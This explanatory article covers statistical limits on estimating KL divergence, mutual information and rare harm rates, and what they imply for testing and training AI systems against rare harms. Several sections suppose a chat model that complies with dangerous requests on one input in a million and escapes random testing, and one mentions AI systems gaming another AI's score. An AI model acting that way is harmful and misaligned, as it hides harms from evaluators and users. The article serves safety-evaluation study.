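# Statistical limits on estimating divergences, and how much data it takes to train an AI system to avoid rare harms

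## The quantities involved and why rare events matter to them

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and it is now widely used in statistics, information theory and machine learning. In most applications the exact distributions are unknown, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. These estimates can be badly wrong because events too rare to appear in the sample may account for most of the true value. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem when they want a system to respond well to dangerous requests that occur once in a million conversations, because a random test will probably contain none of them. This similarity raises the question of whether the theorems that limit how well divergences can be estimated also set a minimum on the amount of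 data needed for safety training.

### Samples, estimates and their errors

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A fair coin has the distribution (1/2, 1/2). A sample consists of outcomes drawn from a distribution, and the calculations below assume independent draws. A researcher uses the sample to estimate some feature of the distribution.

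Tests of AI systems have this form. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for evaluation statistics, describes an evaluation as an experiment that gives a noisy estimate of a quantity in a wider population. *New Report* (2026), which announced a guide to the subject from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger universe of similar questions. Safety claims usually concern the larger universe. They are claims about a harm rate, which is the probability that a system produces a harmful output under a stated distribution of inputs and a stated scoring rule.

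Bias is the average value of an estimate over many repeated samples, minus the true value. Suppose someone who does not know how many faces a die has rolls it twice and takes the higher roll as an estimate of the highest face. For a six-sided die, the higher roll averages only 4.47 because often neither roll is a six, so the estimate has a bias of −1.53. Variance measures the scatter of an estimate as its average squared distance from its own mean. If a system gives harmful replies to 1% of inputs, a test on 1,000 random inputs will find ten harmful replies on average. The estimated harm rate then has a variance of about 0.00001 and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

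A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. In the simplest method NIST describes, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number, and the interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. Ten harmful replies in 1,000 give an interval from 0.4% to 1.6%. With no harmful replies in 1,000, the standard deviation is zero, so the method gives an interval of zero width around a harm rate of zero, even though the true rate could be higher. The usual standard error can also be too small when a test includes repeated runs on the same inputs, because these add less information than fresh inputs do. *evalci* cites 2024 work by Miller in which standard errors that allowed for the repetition were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

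### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution P is. It is the average of −ln P(x) over outcomes x drawn from P, and −ln P(x) is larger for less probable outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while a coin that lands tails on average once in a hundred tosses has an entropy of about 0.06 nats.

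Cross-entropy measures how badly Q predicts outcomes that come from P. It is the average of −ln Q(x) over those outcomes. If P is the fair coin and Q the lopsided one, the cross-entropy is 2.31 nats. Most of that comes from tails, which Q gives a probability of 0.01. Developers train language models by lowering this quantity, with human text in place of P and the model's predictions in place of Q.

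KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, here 2.31 − 0.69, or 1.61 nats after rounding. Written out,

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln ( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the probability of an outcome under P divided by its probability under Q. For tails it is 50 and for heads about 0.51. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

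The order of the two distributions matters. KL(Q||P), which averages over the lopsided coin's tosses, is 0.64 nats, well under half the value in the other direction. KL(P||Q) is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome that Q rules out. With infinitely many outcomes, it can be infinite even if Q rules out nothing, provided Q's probabilities shrink much faster than P's at the extremes.

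Now suppose the lopsided coin is even more lopsided, and a researcher knows P but can learn about Q only from 100,000 tosses.

| Probability of tails under Q | KL divergence, averaging under P (nats) | KL divergence, averaging under Q (nats) | Chance that 100,000 tosses of Q show no tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.64 | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 0.69 | 90% |
| 1 in a trillion | 13.1 | 0.69 | over 99.9999% |
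| 0 | infinite | 0.69 | 100% |

In the last three rows, the researcher will most likely see 100,000 heads and no tails, which is consistent with a divergence of 6.2 nats, 13.1 nats or infinity. The divergence in the other direction barely changes, because it is an average taken under Q, and an outcome that Q almost never produces has almost no weight in that average.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, identify the same problem in a formula that many estimators use. The formula contains the average of an exponential under Q. Extremely rare events can dominate this average, but samples from Q will not include them. McAllester and Stratos build on this weakness to prove that a distribution-free lower bound, one that must hold with stated confidence whatever distribution produced the samples, cannot exceed about ln N nats when computed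 from N samples.

### Mutual information, and where these quantities occur in training

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users write in English and half in French, and that the chatbot always replies in the user's language. Each matching pair of languages then has a probability of 1/2, whereas it would have a probability of 1/4 if the two were independent. The density ratio is therefore 2, and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the languages match only nine times in ten, the mutual information drops to 0.37 nats.

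Mutual information matters most in representation learning, where a developer trains a system to turn an image or a sentence into a compact code that keeps the meaning and discards the noise. McAllester and Stratos list methods based on mutual information, from the Brown clustering of words in 1992 to contrastive predictive coding in 2018. Developers use KL divergence when fine-tuning a language model, to penalise it for departing from a reference model, which is often the same model before fine-tuning. Safety evaluation mainly measures harm rates, where the rare event is a harmful reply or the input that triggers it.

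### The outlier lemma

If an event has probability at most 1/N on each draw, with N at least 2, then N independent draws will all miss it with probability at least 1/4. McAllester and Stratos call this the outlier risk lemma.

One draw misses with probability 1 − p, so all N draws miss with probability (1 − p)^N. Since p is at most 1/N, this is at least (1 − 1/N)^N, which equals 1/4 when N is 2 and does not fall as N grows. To see why it does not fall, consider N copies of 1 − 1/N and a single 1. Their product is (1 − 1/N)^N, and their average is N/(N + 1) = 1 − 1/(N + 1). By the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, the product of N + 1 positive numbers never exceeds their average raised to the power N + 1. Hence (1 − 1/N)^N is at most (1 − 1/(N + 1))^(N + 1), and the probability that all N draws miss is at least 1/4 whenever N is at least 2.

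When p is exactly 1/N, the chance of a miss is 0.349 for N = 10 and 0.366 for N = 100. As N grows, this chance, (1 − 1/N)^N, tends to 1/e, about 0.368, because its logarithm, N ln(1 − 1/N), tends to −1. An event expected once on average in N draws is therefore absent from more than a third of samples when N is large. By the same reasoning, if an event has probability c/N for some fixed c, the chance that it is absent tends to e^(−c).

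The lemma holds for any event and any system under test. It assumes passive sampling, meaning that the tester draws cases at random from a fixed distribution and does not steer towards failures.

### Two models that differ on one input in a million

Two chat models, A and B, might behave identically except on one millionth of the inputs users send, where A refuses and B complies. If a tester gives B 100,000 inputs drawn at random from real use, the probability that none of them is among those rare inputs is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 0.905. So the tester will miss the difference about 90% of the time, however carefully they score the replies.

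A clean result is also weak evidence that the model is A. Suppose the tester began with even odds between A and B. Model A always passes and B passes with probability 0.905, so after a pass the tester should still put the chance of B at 0.905/1.905, or 47.5%. Even with a million test inputs, the tester would miss the difference 37% of the time. A service with ten million requests a day would send the model about ten of the critical inputs daily.

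Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a similar, larger-scale case in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply when it should refuse. An evaluation on a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, likewise begin with a model that gives safe answers throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

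The KL divergence between A and B is a poor guide to how much their difference matters. Suppose one input in a million is critical, and on those inputs A complies with a probability of one in a billion while B always complies. KL(B||A) is ln(1,000,000,000), about 20.7 nats, on a critical input, but only 0.00002 nats when averaged over all inputs, which looks negligible. KL(A||B) is infinite, because A almost always refuses on critical inputs and B never does. The harm rates differ by one in a million regardless of which divergence is used.

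### Four tasks

Estimating a divergence, estimating a harm rate, finding a failure and training it away are four different tasks, and a limit on one does not necessarily apply to the others. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers testing of software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft, treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate problems. One method can still address several of them. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a way to estimate the failure probability that also finds failures, including the most likely ones. But a tester who has found one failing input does not yet know how often users will send it.

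Cross-entropy is easier to estimate than KL divergence, even though the two are closely related. McAllester and Stratos note that if a model's loss on any single outcome is at most F nats, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss over N samples lies within F√(ln(2/δ)/2N) of the true cross-entropy, whatever the distribution. With F = 10, N = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.04 nats. This guarantee does not extend to KL divergence, which also depends on the entropy of P, because there is no comparable lower bound for entropy. A harm rate is an average of zeros and ones, so the same formula applies with F = 1 and gives a margin of 0.4 percentage points. That is precise enough for a harm that affects one user in twenty, but about four thousand times too coarse for the difference between A and B.

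Finding a failure can take far fewer tests than measuring its rate by passive sampling, because the tester can use directed search, which means choosing, building or optimising cases so that failures turn up more often than by chance. Suppose all the critical inputs concern one chemical process, one request in a thousand concerns that process, and one in a thousand of those requests triggers B. Then 5,000 tests confined to that topic will find at least one failure with probability 99.3%. Importance sampling uses the results of such a search to estimate the harm rate in real use. It weights each case by its density ratio, which is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Here the weight is 1/1,000, so five failures in 5,000 tests give the correct rate of one in a million. The reduction in tests depends on the tester's guess about the topic, and the estimate omits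 failures outside it.

Unlike the other tasks, training a failure away changes the system, which the lemma and the calculations above treat as fixed. Schwarzer and Niekum build on this difference by retraining the model until its behaviour on common inputs predicts its worst failures. They argue that how a model handles everyday requests may reveal almost nothing about how it handles unusual ones, in which case even the best forecasting method will fail if it has only the everyday results.

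Data-driven safety training, which shapes behaviour through examples or scored outputs, might likewise fix B without using any critical inputs, if the refusals B learned on similar requests carry over. It might also fix B's response to the one input that a tester found but not its responses to many variants of that input. The outcome depends on how the system generalises from its training examples, which the outlier lemma does not account for.

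## Theorems on estimating KL divergence and mutual information

Estimating a divergence has the most developed theory of the four tasks. Most proofs of its negative results alter one of two distributions in a way that a sample will often fail to reveal, then show that the divergence has changed a great deal.

### A ceiling on the KL divergence that a sample can certify

Suppose a researcher knows P exactly but has only N independent samples from Q, and uses P and the samples to compute a lower bound B on KL(P||Q). The bound is distribution-free if, for any P and Q, B is no larger than the true divergence with probability at least 1 − δ. McAllester and Stratos prove that, when N is at least 2, any distribution-free B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. With a million samples and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), B therefore exceeds ln N, about 13.8 nats, at most 4% of the time, even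 if the true divergence is a thousand nats or infinite.

The proof compares Q with a second distribution that contains a small share of P:

Q′(x) = (1 − 1/N) Q(x) + (1/N) P(x).

Q′(x) is at least P(x)/N for every outcome, so the density ratio P(x)/Q′(x) is at most N, and its logarithm is at most ln N. KL(P||Q′) is the average of this logarithm under P, so it is also at most ln N.

B must be safe for every distribution, including Q′. If the sample comes from Q′, B can exceed KL(P||Q′) with probability at most δ, so it can exceed ln N with probability at most δ.

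But a sample from Q′ may be indistinguishable from a sample from Q. We can draw from Q′ by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/N, then drawing from P after heads and from Q after tails. By the outlier lemma, all N tosses land tails with probability at least 1/4, in which case the whole sample comes from Q.

Let p be the probability that B exceeds ln N when the sample comes from Q. When the sample comes from Q′, B exceeds ln N with probability at least p/4, because at least a quarter of the time the sample is one from Q. The guarantee limits this probability to δ, so p is at most 4δ, which completes the proof.

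For the fair coin P and the coin Q that lands tails once in a trillion tosses, KL(P||Q) is 13.1 nats. With N = 100,000, the mixture Q′ lands tails about five times in a million, and KL(P||Q′) is 5.4 nats. But 100,000 tosses of Q′ show no tails 61% of the time, so a researcher who reports "at least 10 nats" after seeing 100,000 heads would be wrong that often when the samples come from Q′. At 95% confidence, the most they can report is "at least 4.5 nats", because a coin with a tails probability above 0.00003 would have shown at least one tail with probability over 95%.

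That is well below the ceiling of ln N, here 11.5 nats, because half of P's tosses land heads, where the density ratio is small. The researcher can get much closer to the ceiling if P and Q have no outcomes in common. With a million samples from Q, none of which P could produce, they can certify 12.7 nats at 95% confidence, so the ceiling is not just an artifact of the proof technique. Certifying D nats takes at least about e^D samples, or 485 million for 20 nats.

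The same ln N appears in the Donsker–Varadhan bound, the formula mentioned earlier that many estimators use. For any bounded function f, KL(P||Q) is at least the average of f under P minus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Suppose f ranges from 0 to F. The samples give the highest possible value, F, when f equals F on every sample from P and 0 on every sample from Q. But the samples from Q may have missed an event of probability 1/N on which f also equals F, which would raise the average of e^f to at least e^F/N. Allowing for this event lowers the bound to F − ln(e^F/N), which equals ln N for any F. A 2018 paper on MINE, an estimator that uses this bound, claimed that the number of samples needed for accuracy grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality.

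### From KL divergence to mutual information

The ln n ceiling still applies when the researcher has only samples from P. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state it for n samples from each distribution, and conclude that a lower bound on mutual information needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos consider it awkward to apply their KL theorem directly to mutual information, because doing so assumes that someone knows the joint distribution of two variables but cannot compute the distribution of either one alone. They therefore give a separate argument based on entropy.

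For discrete variables, the mutual information between X and Y never exceeds the entropy of X, so a safe lower bound on the mutual information is also a safe lower bound on the entropy. It remains to show that N samples are not enough to certify a large entropy.

A second distribution can be built from the first by keeping the kN² most probable outcomes unchanged, where k is a constant, and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² outcomes. The new distribution has at most 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). Each outcome outside the first kN² has a probability of at most 1/(kN²) in both distributions. A sample of N contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs of draws, so the chance that any of these rare outcomes appears twice is at most about 1/(2k), as in the birthday problem. If none does, the two distributions give the same number of outcomes seen once, twice and so on,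 and an estimator that uses only these counts cannot tell the distributions apart.

The ceiling is ln(2kN²), and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. Setting δ = 0.01 and k = 34 gives a probability of 96% and a ceiling of 2 ln N + 4.2. McAllester and Stratos state the result as 2 ln N + 5 for samples of at least 50 pairs, which is 32.6 nats for a million pairs. The limit also applies to continuous variables because their mutual information is the highest value obtainable by sorting them into discrete bins.

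A variant of the argument avoids the restriction to counts. Suppose we draw N² pairs from the true distribution and make a new distribution in which each is equally likely. Its mutual information is at most ln N², or 2 ln N. With probability above one half, N draws from it pick N different pairs from the list, and these then have the same distribution as N fresh draws from the original. The last step of the KL proof then shows that any safe lower bound exceeds 2 ln N with probability at most 2δ.

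The factor of 2 on the logarithm reduces the number of pairs required, but that number still grows exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos consider variables such as related articles or images, which may share hundreds of bits. Certifying even 100 bits (69 nats) under the 2 ln N + 5 ceiling would take at least 90 trillion pairs.

### The distribution-free condition

In both proofs, McAllester and Stratos apply the guarantee to a distribution Q′ constructed to defeat it. They note that this step is valid only because the bound must hold for every distribution. A researcher with good reason to exclude Q′ could certify a larger lower bound, but that reason would have to come from outside the sample, which may look the same under Q and Q′.

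The mean is a simpler quantity than KL divergence, but estimating it has a similar problem when the variable has no upper or lower limit. The Bahadur–Savage theorem, set out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), shows that a confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean must have infinite expected length, because a very large value with a very small probability can shift the mean by any amount and still be absent from the sample. KL divergence is the mean of ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which also has no upper limit.

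For KL divergence, though, a sample can give a lower bound but may give no upper bound. After 100,000 heads, the researcher could certify a divergence of at least 4.5 nats but could not set an upper limit, because the sample was also consistent with an infinite divergence. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes a family of quantities with this property. For example, one can say with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks but not that it has at most three, since further peaks may be too small to detect. Donoho's method takes the lowest value of the quantity among all distributions compatible with the sample. A developer can therefore use samples alone to show that two models differ, but may be unable to show that they are close in KL divergence.

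Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, extend the entropy argument to a wider class of divergences and find that the ceiling depends on how the divergence treats large density ratios. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their ceiling for it is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which imposes almost no limit because total variation cannot exceed 1. They use this result to argue for total variation when one AI system scores the outputs of others that may try to game the score.

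Switching to total variation removes the ceiling, and total variation is easier to estimate because rare events contribute little to it. The fair coin is at a distance of almost exactly 0.5 from a coin that lands tails once in a million tosses, and also from one that lands tails once in a trillion. But the switch doesn't make rare harms easier to detect. Models A and B differ on one input in a million, so the total variation distance between their behaviour in use is also about one in a million, and an estimate accurate to 0.01 can't show whether B's failure exists.

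### Worst-case error for discrete distributions

A researcher may accept an estimate that is usually close but isn't guaranteed to be close in any individual case. Such an estimate is usually judged by minimax risk, the error of the best possible estimator on the worst distribution in a given class, measured here as average squared error. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, prove that this risk is infinite for the class of all pairs of distributions with finite divergence, however large the sample and even if there are only two possible outcomes.

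Their example again uses a fair coin for P. One version of Q gives tails a probability of e^(−s), and another gives it 1/(2s). With s = 10,000, the first divergence is about 4,999 nats and the second about 4.3. A thousand tosses of Q show no tails 95% of the time under the second version and practically always under the first. After a thousand heads, any estimate must be wrong by about 2,500 nats or more for one of the two versions. Raising s makes the samples even harder to tell apart and increases the error without limit. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) reach the same conclusion in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*. They explain it by continuity, since a small change in Q changes the samples only slightly but can change the divergence enormously.

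Both papers then assume that the density ratio P(x)/Q(x) is never more than u. The divergence is then at most ln u, and accurate estimation becomes possible. With S possible outcomes, the best estimators need more than the order of S/ln S samples from P and S u/ln S from Q. If either sample is smaller than its order, every estimator's worst-case error stays above some fixed positive level.

The factor u applies only to the samples from Q. An outcome with probability 1/S under P may have a probability as low as 1/(S u) under Q, and a researcher would need about S u draws from Q to expect to see it once. The minimax results are also consistent with the ln N ceiling, because the required number of samples from Q is larger than u, so its logarithm is larger than ln u, the largest possible divergence. Under these conditions, a divergence can therefore be estimated accurately only if it is below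 ln N.

The simplest estimator counts how often each outcome occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula for KL divergence. It gives infinity whenever an outcome appears in the sample from P but not in the sample from Q. To avoid this, Bu and colleagues add a constant to each of Q's counts, and Han and colleagues replace a frequency of zero with 1/n, where n is the number of samples from Q. These versions need more than the order of S samples from P and S u from Q. To remove the remaining factor of ln S, both teams use the frequencies only for common outcomes. For rare outcomes, the logarithm is steep, so small errors in frequency cause a large bias. Both teams therefore replace the logarithm there with a polynomial, which they can estimate without bias.

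The table assumes 100,000 outcomes and a density ratio of at most 1,000, which limits the divergence to 6.9 nats. It leaves out constant factors, which the theorems do not specify.

| | Repaired frequency estimator | Best possible estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Order of samples needed from P | 100,000 | 8,700 |
| Order of samples needed from Q | 100 million | 8.7 million |
| Typical worst-case error with 2 million samples from P and a billion from Q (nats) | 0.15 | 0.01 |

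The improvement is useful, but it is too small to make estimation practical when outcomes are whole texts. A reply of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^80 possible forms, and dividing that number by its logarithm, about 184, still leaves far more samples than anyone could collect. Estimating a divergence between distributions over texts therefore requires assumptions that these theorems don't make, such as that similar texts have similar probabilities.

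### Continuous distributions

For continuous distributions, that kind of structure is usually smoothness. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, show that no estimator works uniformly well without any restriction on the distributions. Their example compares a uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1 with a density made of many flat steps. For any sample size, there can be too many steps for the sample to reveal their heights.

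Zhao and Lai also analyse an estimator based on nearest neighbours. For each sample from P, it compares the distance to the nearest other samples from P with the distance to the nearest samples from Q. If Q has low density in that region, its samples lie further away, which indicates a high density ratio. Zhao and Lai assume smooth densities, limits on the tails and, to control the variance, a bounded density ratio. They prove that under these assumptions the estimator converges and no other method can do much better in the worst case.

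Convergence can be very slow when the data have many dimensions. If both densities have bounded support and stay above some positive level, the bound on the bias is proportional to (ln n/n)^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the smaller of the two sample sizes. In ten dimensions, raising n from a million to a billion only roughly halves the bound.

### Learning a distribution in KL divergence

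A related problem is to learn the distribution itself, using n samples from an unknown P to produce a distribution P̂ for which KL(P||P̂) is small. This is closer to training a language model, because KL(P||P̂) is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest achievable value.

Using the observed frequencies as P̂ can make the divergence infinite, because they give unseen outcomes a probability of zero. Laplace's classical remedy adds one to every count. With S outcomes, its average error is at most about S/n. The open question was how large the error can be in unlucky samples, which occur with some small probability δ.

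van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, show that the best achievable bound is at least of the order of (S + ln S · ln(1/δ))/n, and they come within a factor of ln ln S on the first term. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, working independently, proved that this order is exact. His estimator adds to each count either one or ln(1/δ)/S, whichever is larger, so it smooths more heavily when the researcher wants more confidence. For squared total variation, the corresponding bound is (S + ln(1/δ))/n, without the extra ln S.

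The extra factor comes from outcomes that the sample has missed. Suppose P puts nearly all its probability on one common outcome and the small remainder, ln(1/δ)/n, on one other outcome. With probability of about δ, all n samples show the common outcome. The researcher can set aside the right amount of probability for unseen outcomes, but doesn't know which one should get it, so has to divide it among all S − 1. With 10,001 outcomes, 100,000 samples and δ = 0.001, the remainder is 0.00007, and the true rare outcome receives only a ten-thousandth of that. This error adds about ln(10,000), or 9.2, times the remainder to the KL divergence, but only about the remainder itself to the total variation distance.

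This penalty is often small. With 10,000 outcomes and δ = 0.001, the numerators of the two bounds are 10,064 for KL divergence and 10,007 for squared total variation, again ignoring constants. The difference is noticeable only when there are few outcomes and the required confidence is very high. With 20 outcomes and δ = 10⁻⁹, the numerators are 82 and 41.

Van der Hoeven and colleagues also show that the gap disappears if every outcome has a probability of at least 32 ln(S/δ)/n. Plain observed frequencies then achieve the total variation rate in KL divergence as well. With 20 outcomes and 99% confidence, each outcome must appear at least about 243 times on average. A million samples would therefore exclude any outcome rarer than about one in 4,100, and a researcher would need about 243 million samples to include an outcome with a probability of one in a million. The researcher cannot check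 the condition from the data, because an outcome that violates it may never have appeared.

These rates are the closest this theory comes to a minimum amount of training data, but they apply to a learner that treats outcomes as unrelated labels. In the class of all distributions on S outcomes, a learner cannot infer from the frequency of one outcome how the remaining probability divides among the others. If a model that has learned to refuse one dangerous request also refuses its paraphrases, it uses a relation between inputs that this class does not include. The S/n rate is therefore not a lower limit for such a model.

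### What the theorems leave open

Assumptions about the distribution can substantially reduce the data needed. Mourtada notes that real distributions often have a few frequent outcomes and many infrequent ones. If only s of the S outcomes have positive probability, his lower limit on the worst-case error is of the order of s ln(eS/s)/n. When 1,000 of 1,000,000 outcomes have positive probability, that is about 7,900/n, compared with 1,000,000/n for a distribution spread over all of them. He also gives an estimator that adapts to this sparsity and doesn't require s as an input.

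A bound on the density ratio is harder to justify from data, but researchers can sometimes guarantee one by design. If they control Q and mix in a 1/u share of P, the ratio cannot exceed u, for the same reason that it could not exceed N in the proof of the ceiling. Similarly, McAllester and Stratos point out that a language model's loss on any outcome has a maximum if the model ultimately falls back on a uniform distribution over characters.

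With such a maximum, a researcher who can compute Q's probabilities can estimate the cross-entropy from a modest sample of P. The cross-entropy exceeds KL(P||Q) by the entropy of P, which is never negative for a discrete distribution, so the estimate gives an upper bound on KL(P||Q) that the ceilings do not affect. Tightening this bound would require a lower bound on the entropy of P, but by the same argument as for mutual information, a sample cannot certify a large one. McAllester and Stratos give the intuition that a high lower bound on the entropy of human text would prove that no model, however intelligent, could predict the text much better than existing ones do.

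The ceilings also do not apply to estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two cross-entropies, each from a trained model. Because each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, their difference may be above or below the true value. An estimate of 100 nats from a few thousand pairs could be accurate. The theorems rule out only a distribution-free proof, from those pairs alone, that the true value is anywhere near that high.

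## Theorems on how much testing shows that a harm is rare

A harm rate is easier to estimate than a KL divergence. If N random tests miss an event of probability 1/N, the estimated harm rate is off by only about 1/N, but the estimated divergence could be off by any amount. The two problems are still related, because an identity expresses the rarity of a harm as a KL divergence, which in turn gives a number of tests.

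### The KL divergence of a rare event

Let P be the distribution of inputs in use, and let A be the set of inputs on which a system fails, with total probability p. If we discard every input outside A, we get the distribution of failing inputs alone, P_A. Each failing input is 1/p times as probable under P_A as under P, because the remaining probabilities must again add up to one. The density ratio is therefore 1/p for every failing input, and

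KL(P_A||P) = ln(1/p).

For model B, which fails on one input in a million, this is 13.8 nats. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds 2.3 nats.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows how many samples from one distribution are needed to estimate an average under another. The number is about e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution, provided that the logarithm of the density ratio usually stays close to its mean. When the aim is to estimate a rare event's probability p to within a small percentage, the target is the sampling distribution conditioned on that event. The divergence is then ln(1/p), so passive sampling needs about e^(ln(1/p)) = 1/p samples.

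Under their theorem, the average relative error with e^(KL + t) samples is at most e^(−t/4), plus a term for how often the log density ratio is well above its mean. With e^(KL − t) samples, the probability that the estimate reaches half the true value is at most e^(−t/2), plus a similar term. Under passive sampling, both extra terms vanish because the density ratio is the same for every failing input. A tester who runs 1/(100p) tests therefore has at most a 10% chance of an estimate above half the true rate. The actual chance is about 1%, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to make the error bounds tight.

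1/p tests are too few for a reliable estimate, because they often include no failure. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the relative error to shrink to zero as events become rarer: the density ratio of a typical failing input, divided by the number of samples n, must tend to zero. For passive sampling, this means that the expected number of failures, np, must grow without limit.

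Beh and colleagues also use an identity that explains what a directed search gains. If the tester draws inputs from another distribution G, which gives the failing inputs a total probability of q, then

KL(P_A||G) = ln(1/q) + KL(P_A||G_A).

The term ln(1/q) depends on how often the search finds a failure, and the other term depends on how much those failures differ from the ones users would encounter. In the earlier example of a dangerous chemical process, one in a thousand tests confined to the right topic fails, and the failures are typical of those users would encounter. The total is 6.9 nats instead of 13.8, so the tester needs about a thousandth as many tests. If some failing inputs lie outside the topic, the divergence is infinite, because tests on the topic will never include them.

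### When KL divergence gives the wrong number of tests

The e^KL rule can greatly underestimate the number of tests needed when some failures are much harder to find than others. Suppose a search often produces the inputs behind 90% of a model's failures, with a density ratio of 10, but almost never produces the inputs behind the other 10%, with a density ratio of a trillion. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(10) + 0.1 ln(10^12), or 4.8 nats, which suggests about 126 tests. Even with many thousands of tests, the estimate would settle about 10% below the true harm rate. The tester would need around ten trillion tests to expect one failure of the harder kind. The results would not reveal the problem, since every failure found would have the same weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn more generally against judging the accuracy of importance sampling by a variance computed from the same samples.

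Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, replace KL divergence with a quantity that accounts for such cases. They define the coverage at M as the share of the target distribution for which the density ratio is at least M, and the integrated coverage as the area under the coverage curve from 0 to M. An estimate accurate to within a fraction ε requires on the order of M/ε samples, where M is the value at which the integrated coverage divided by M has fallen to about ε. They prove that in the hardest cases no method can succeed with fewer.

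For a rare event under passive sampling, the coverage is 1 up to a density ratio of 1/p and 0 beyond it, so the integrated coverage never exceeds 1/p. This gives M = 1/(pε) and a sample size on the order of 1/(pε²). For a harm rate p of one in a million and an accuracy ε of 10%, this is about 100 million tests.

Block and Shetty show that a tester who knows only the KL divergence may need as many as the order of e^(c·KL/ε)/ε tests, for some constant c. With the same harm rate and accuracy, and with c = 1, this is 10^61. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1 under the sampling distribution, is a far better guide. Its bound is of the order of χ²/ε², and χ² is 1/p − 1 here, so it also gives about 100 million tests. KL divergence therefore gives the right order for passive testing only because all failing inputs have the same density ratio,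 and it does not set a minimum number of tests in general.

### The rule of three

A tester often needs only to show that a harm rate is below some limit, not to estimate it. If Q is the behaviour of a safe model and P is harmful behaviour, the mixture from the proof of the ln N ceiling is a model that misbehaves on one input in N, and N random tests can easily miss the misbehaviour.

Suppose all n tests are clean. A model with harm rate p produces this result with probability (1 − p)^n. An upper limit that holds with 95% confidence for every possible model cannot exclude a rate for which this probability is above 5%, because it would then be wrong more than 5% of the time for a model with that rate. The lowest valid limit is therefore the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is about 3/n, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit is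 about 0.3%.

Doctors know this formula as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use it for samples of more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature discussed the rule as early as 1975, and regulators now require it for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials. Veterinary scientists face the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free from an infection. As *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out, certainty would require a perfect test on every animal. A herd is finite, but nobody can list every input a language model might receive.

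| Harm rate | Clean tests needed to exclude it, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence | Tests needed if one fails, 95% confidence | Tests needed to estimate it with a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 100 million |
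| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 100 billion |

These numbers refer to tests of a finished system, not training examples. A developer might reduce a model's harm rate to one in a billion with a few thousand training examples, but would need three billion random tests without a single harm to demonstrate it. After further training, the developer has to start the tests again, because the old model's results do not show how the new one behaves. Testing repeated versions until one passes also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 versions on fresh samples, and each has a harm rate exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will complete its tests without a harm.

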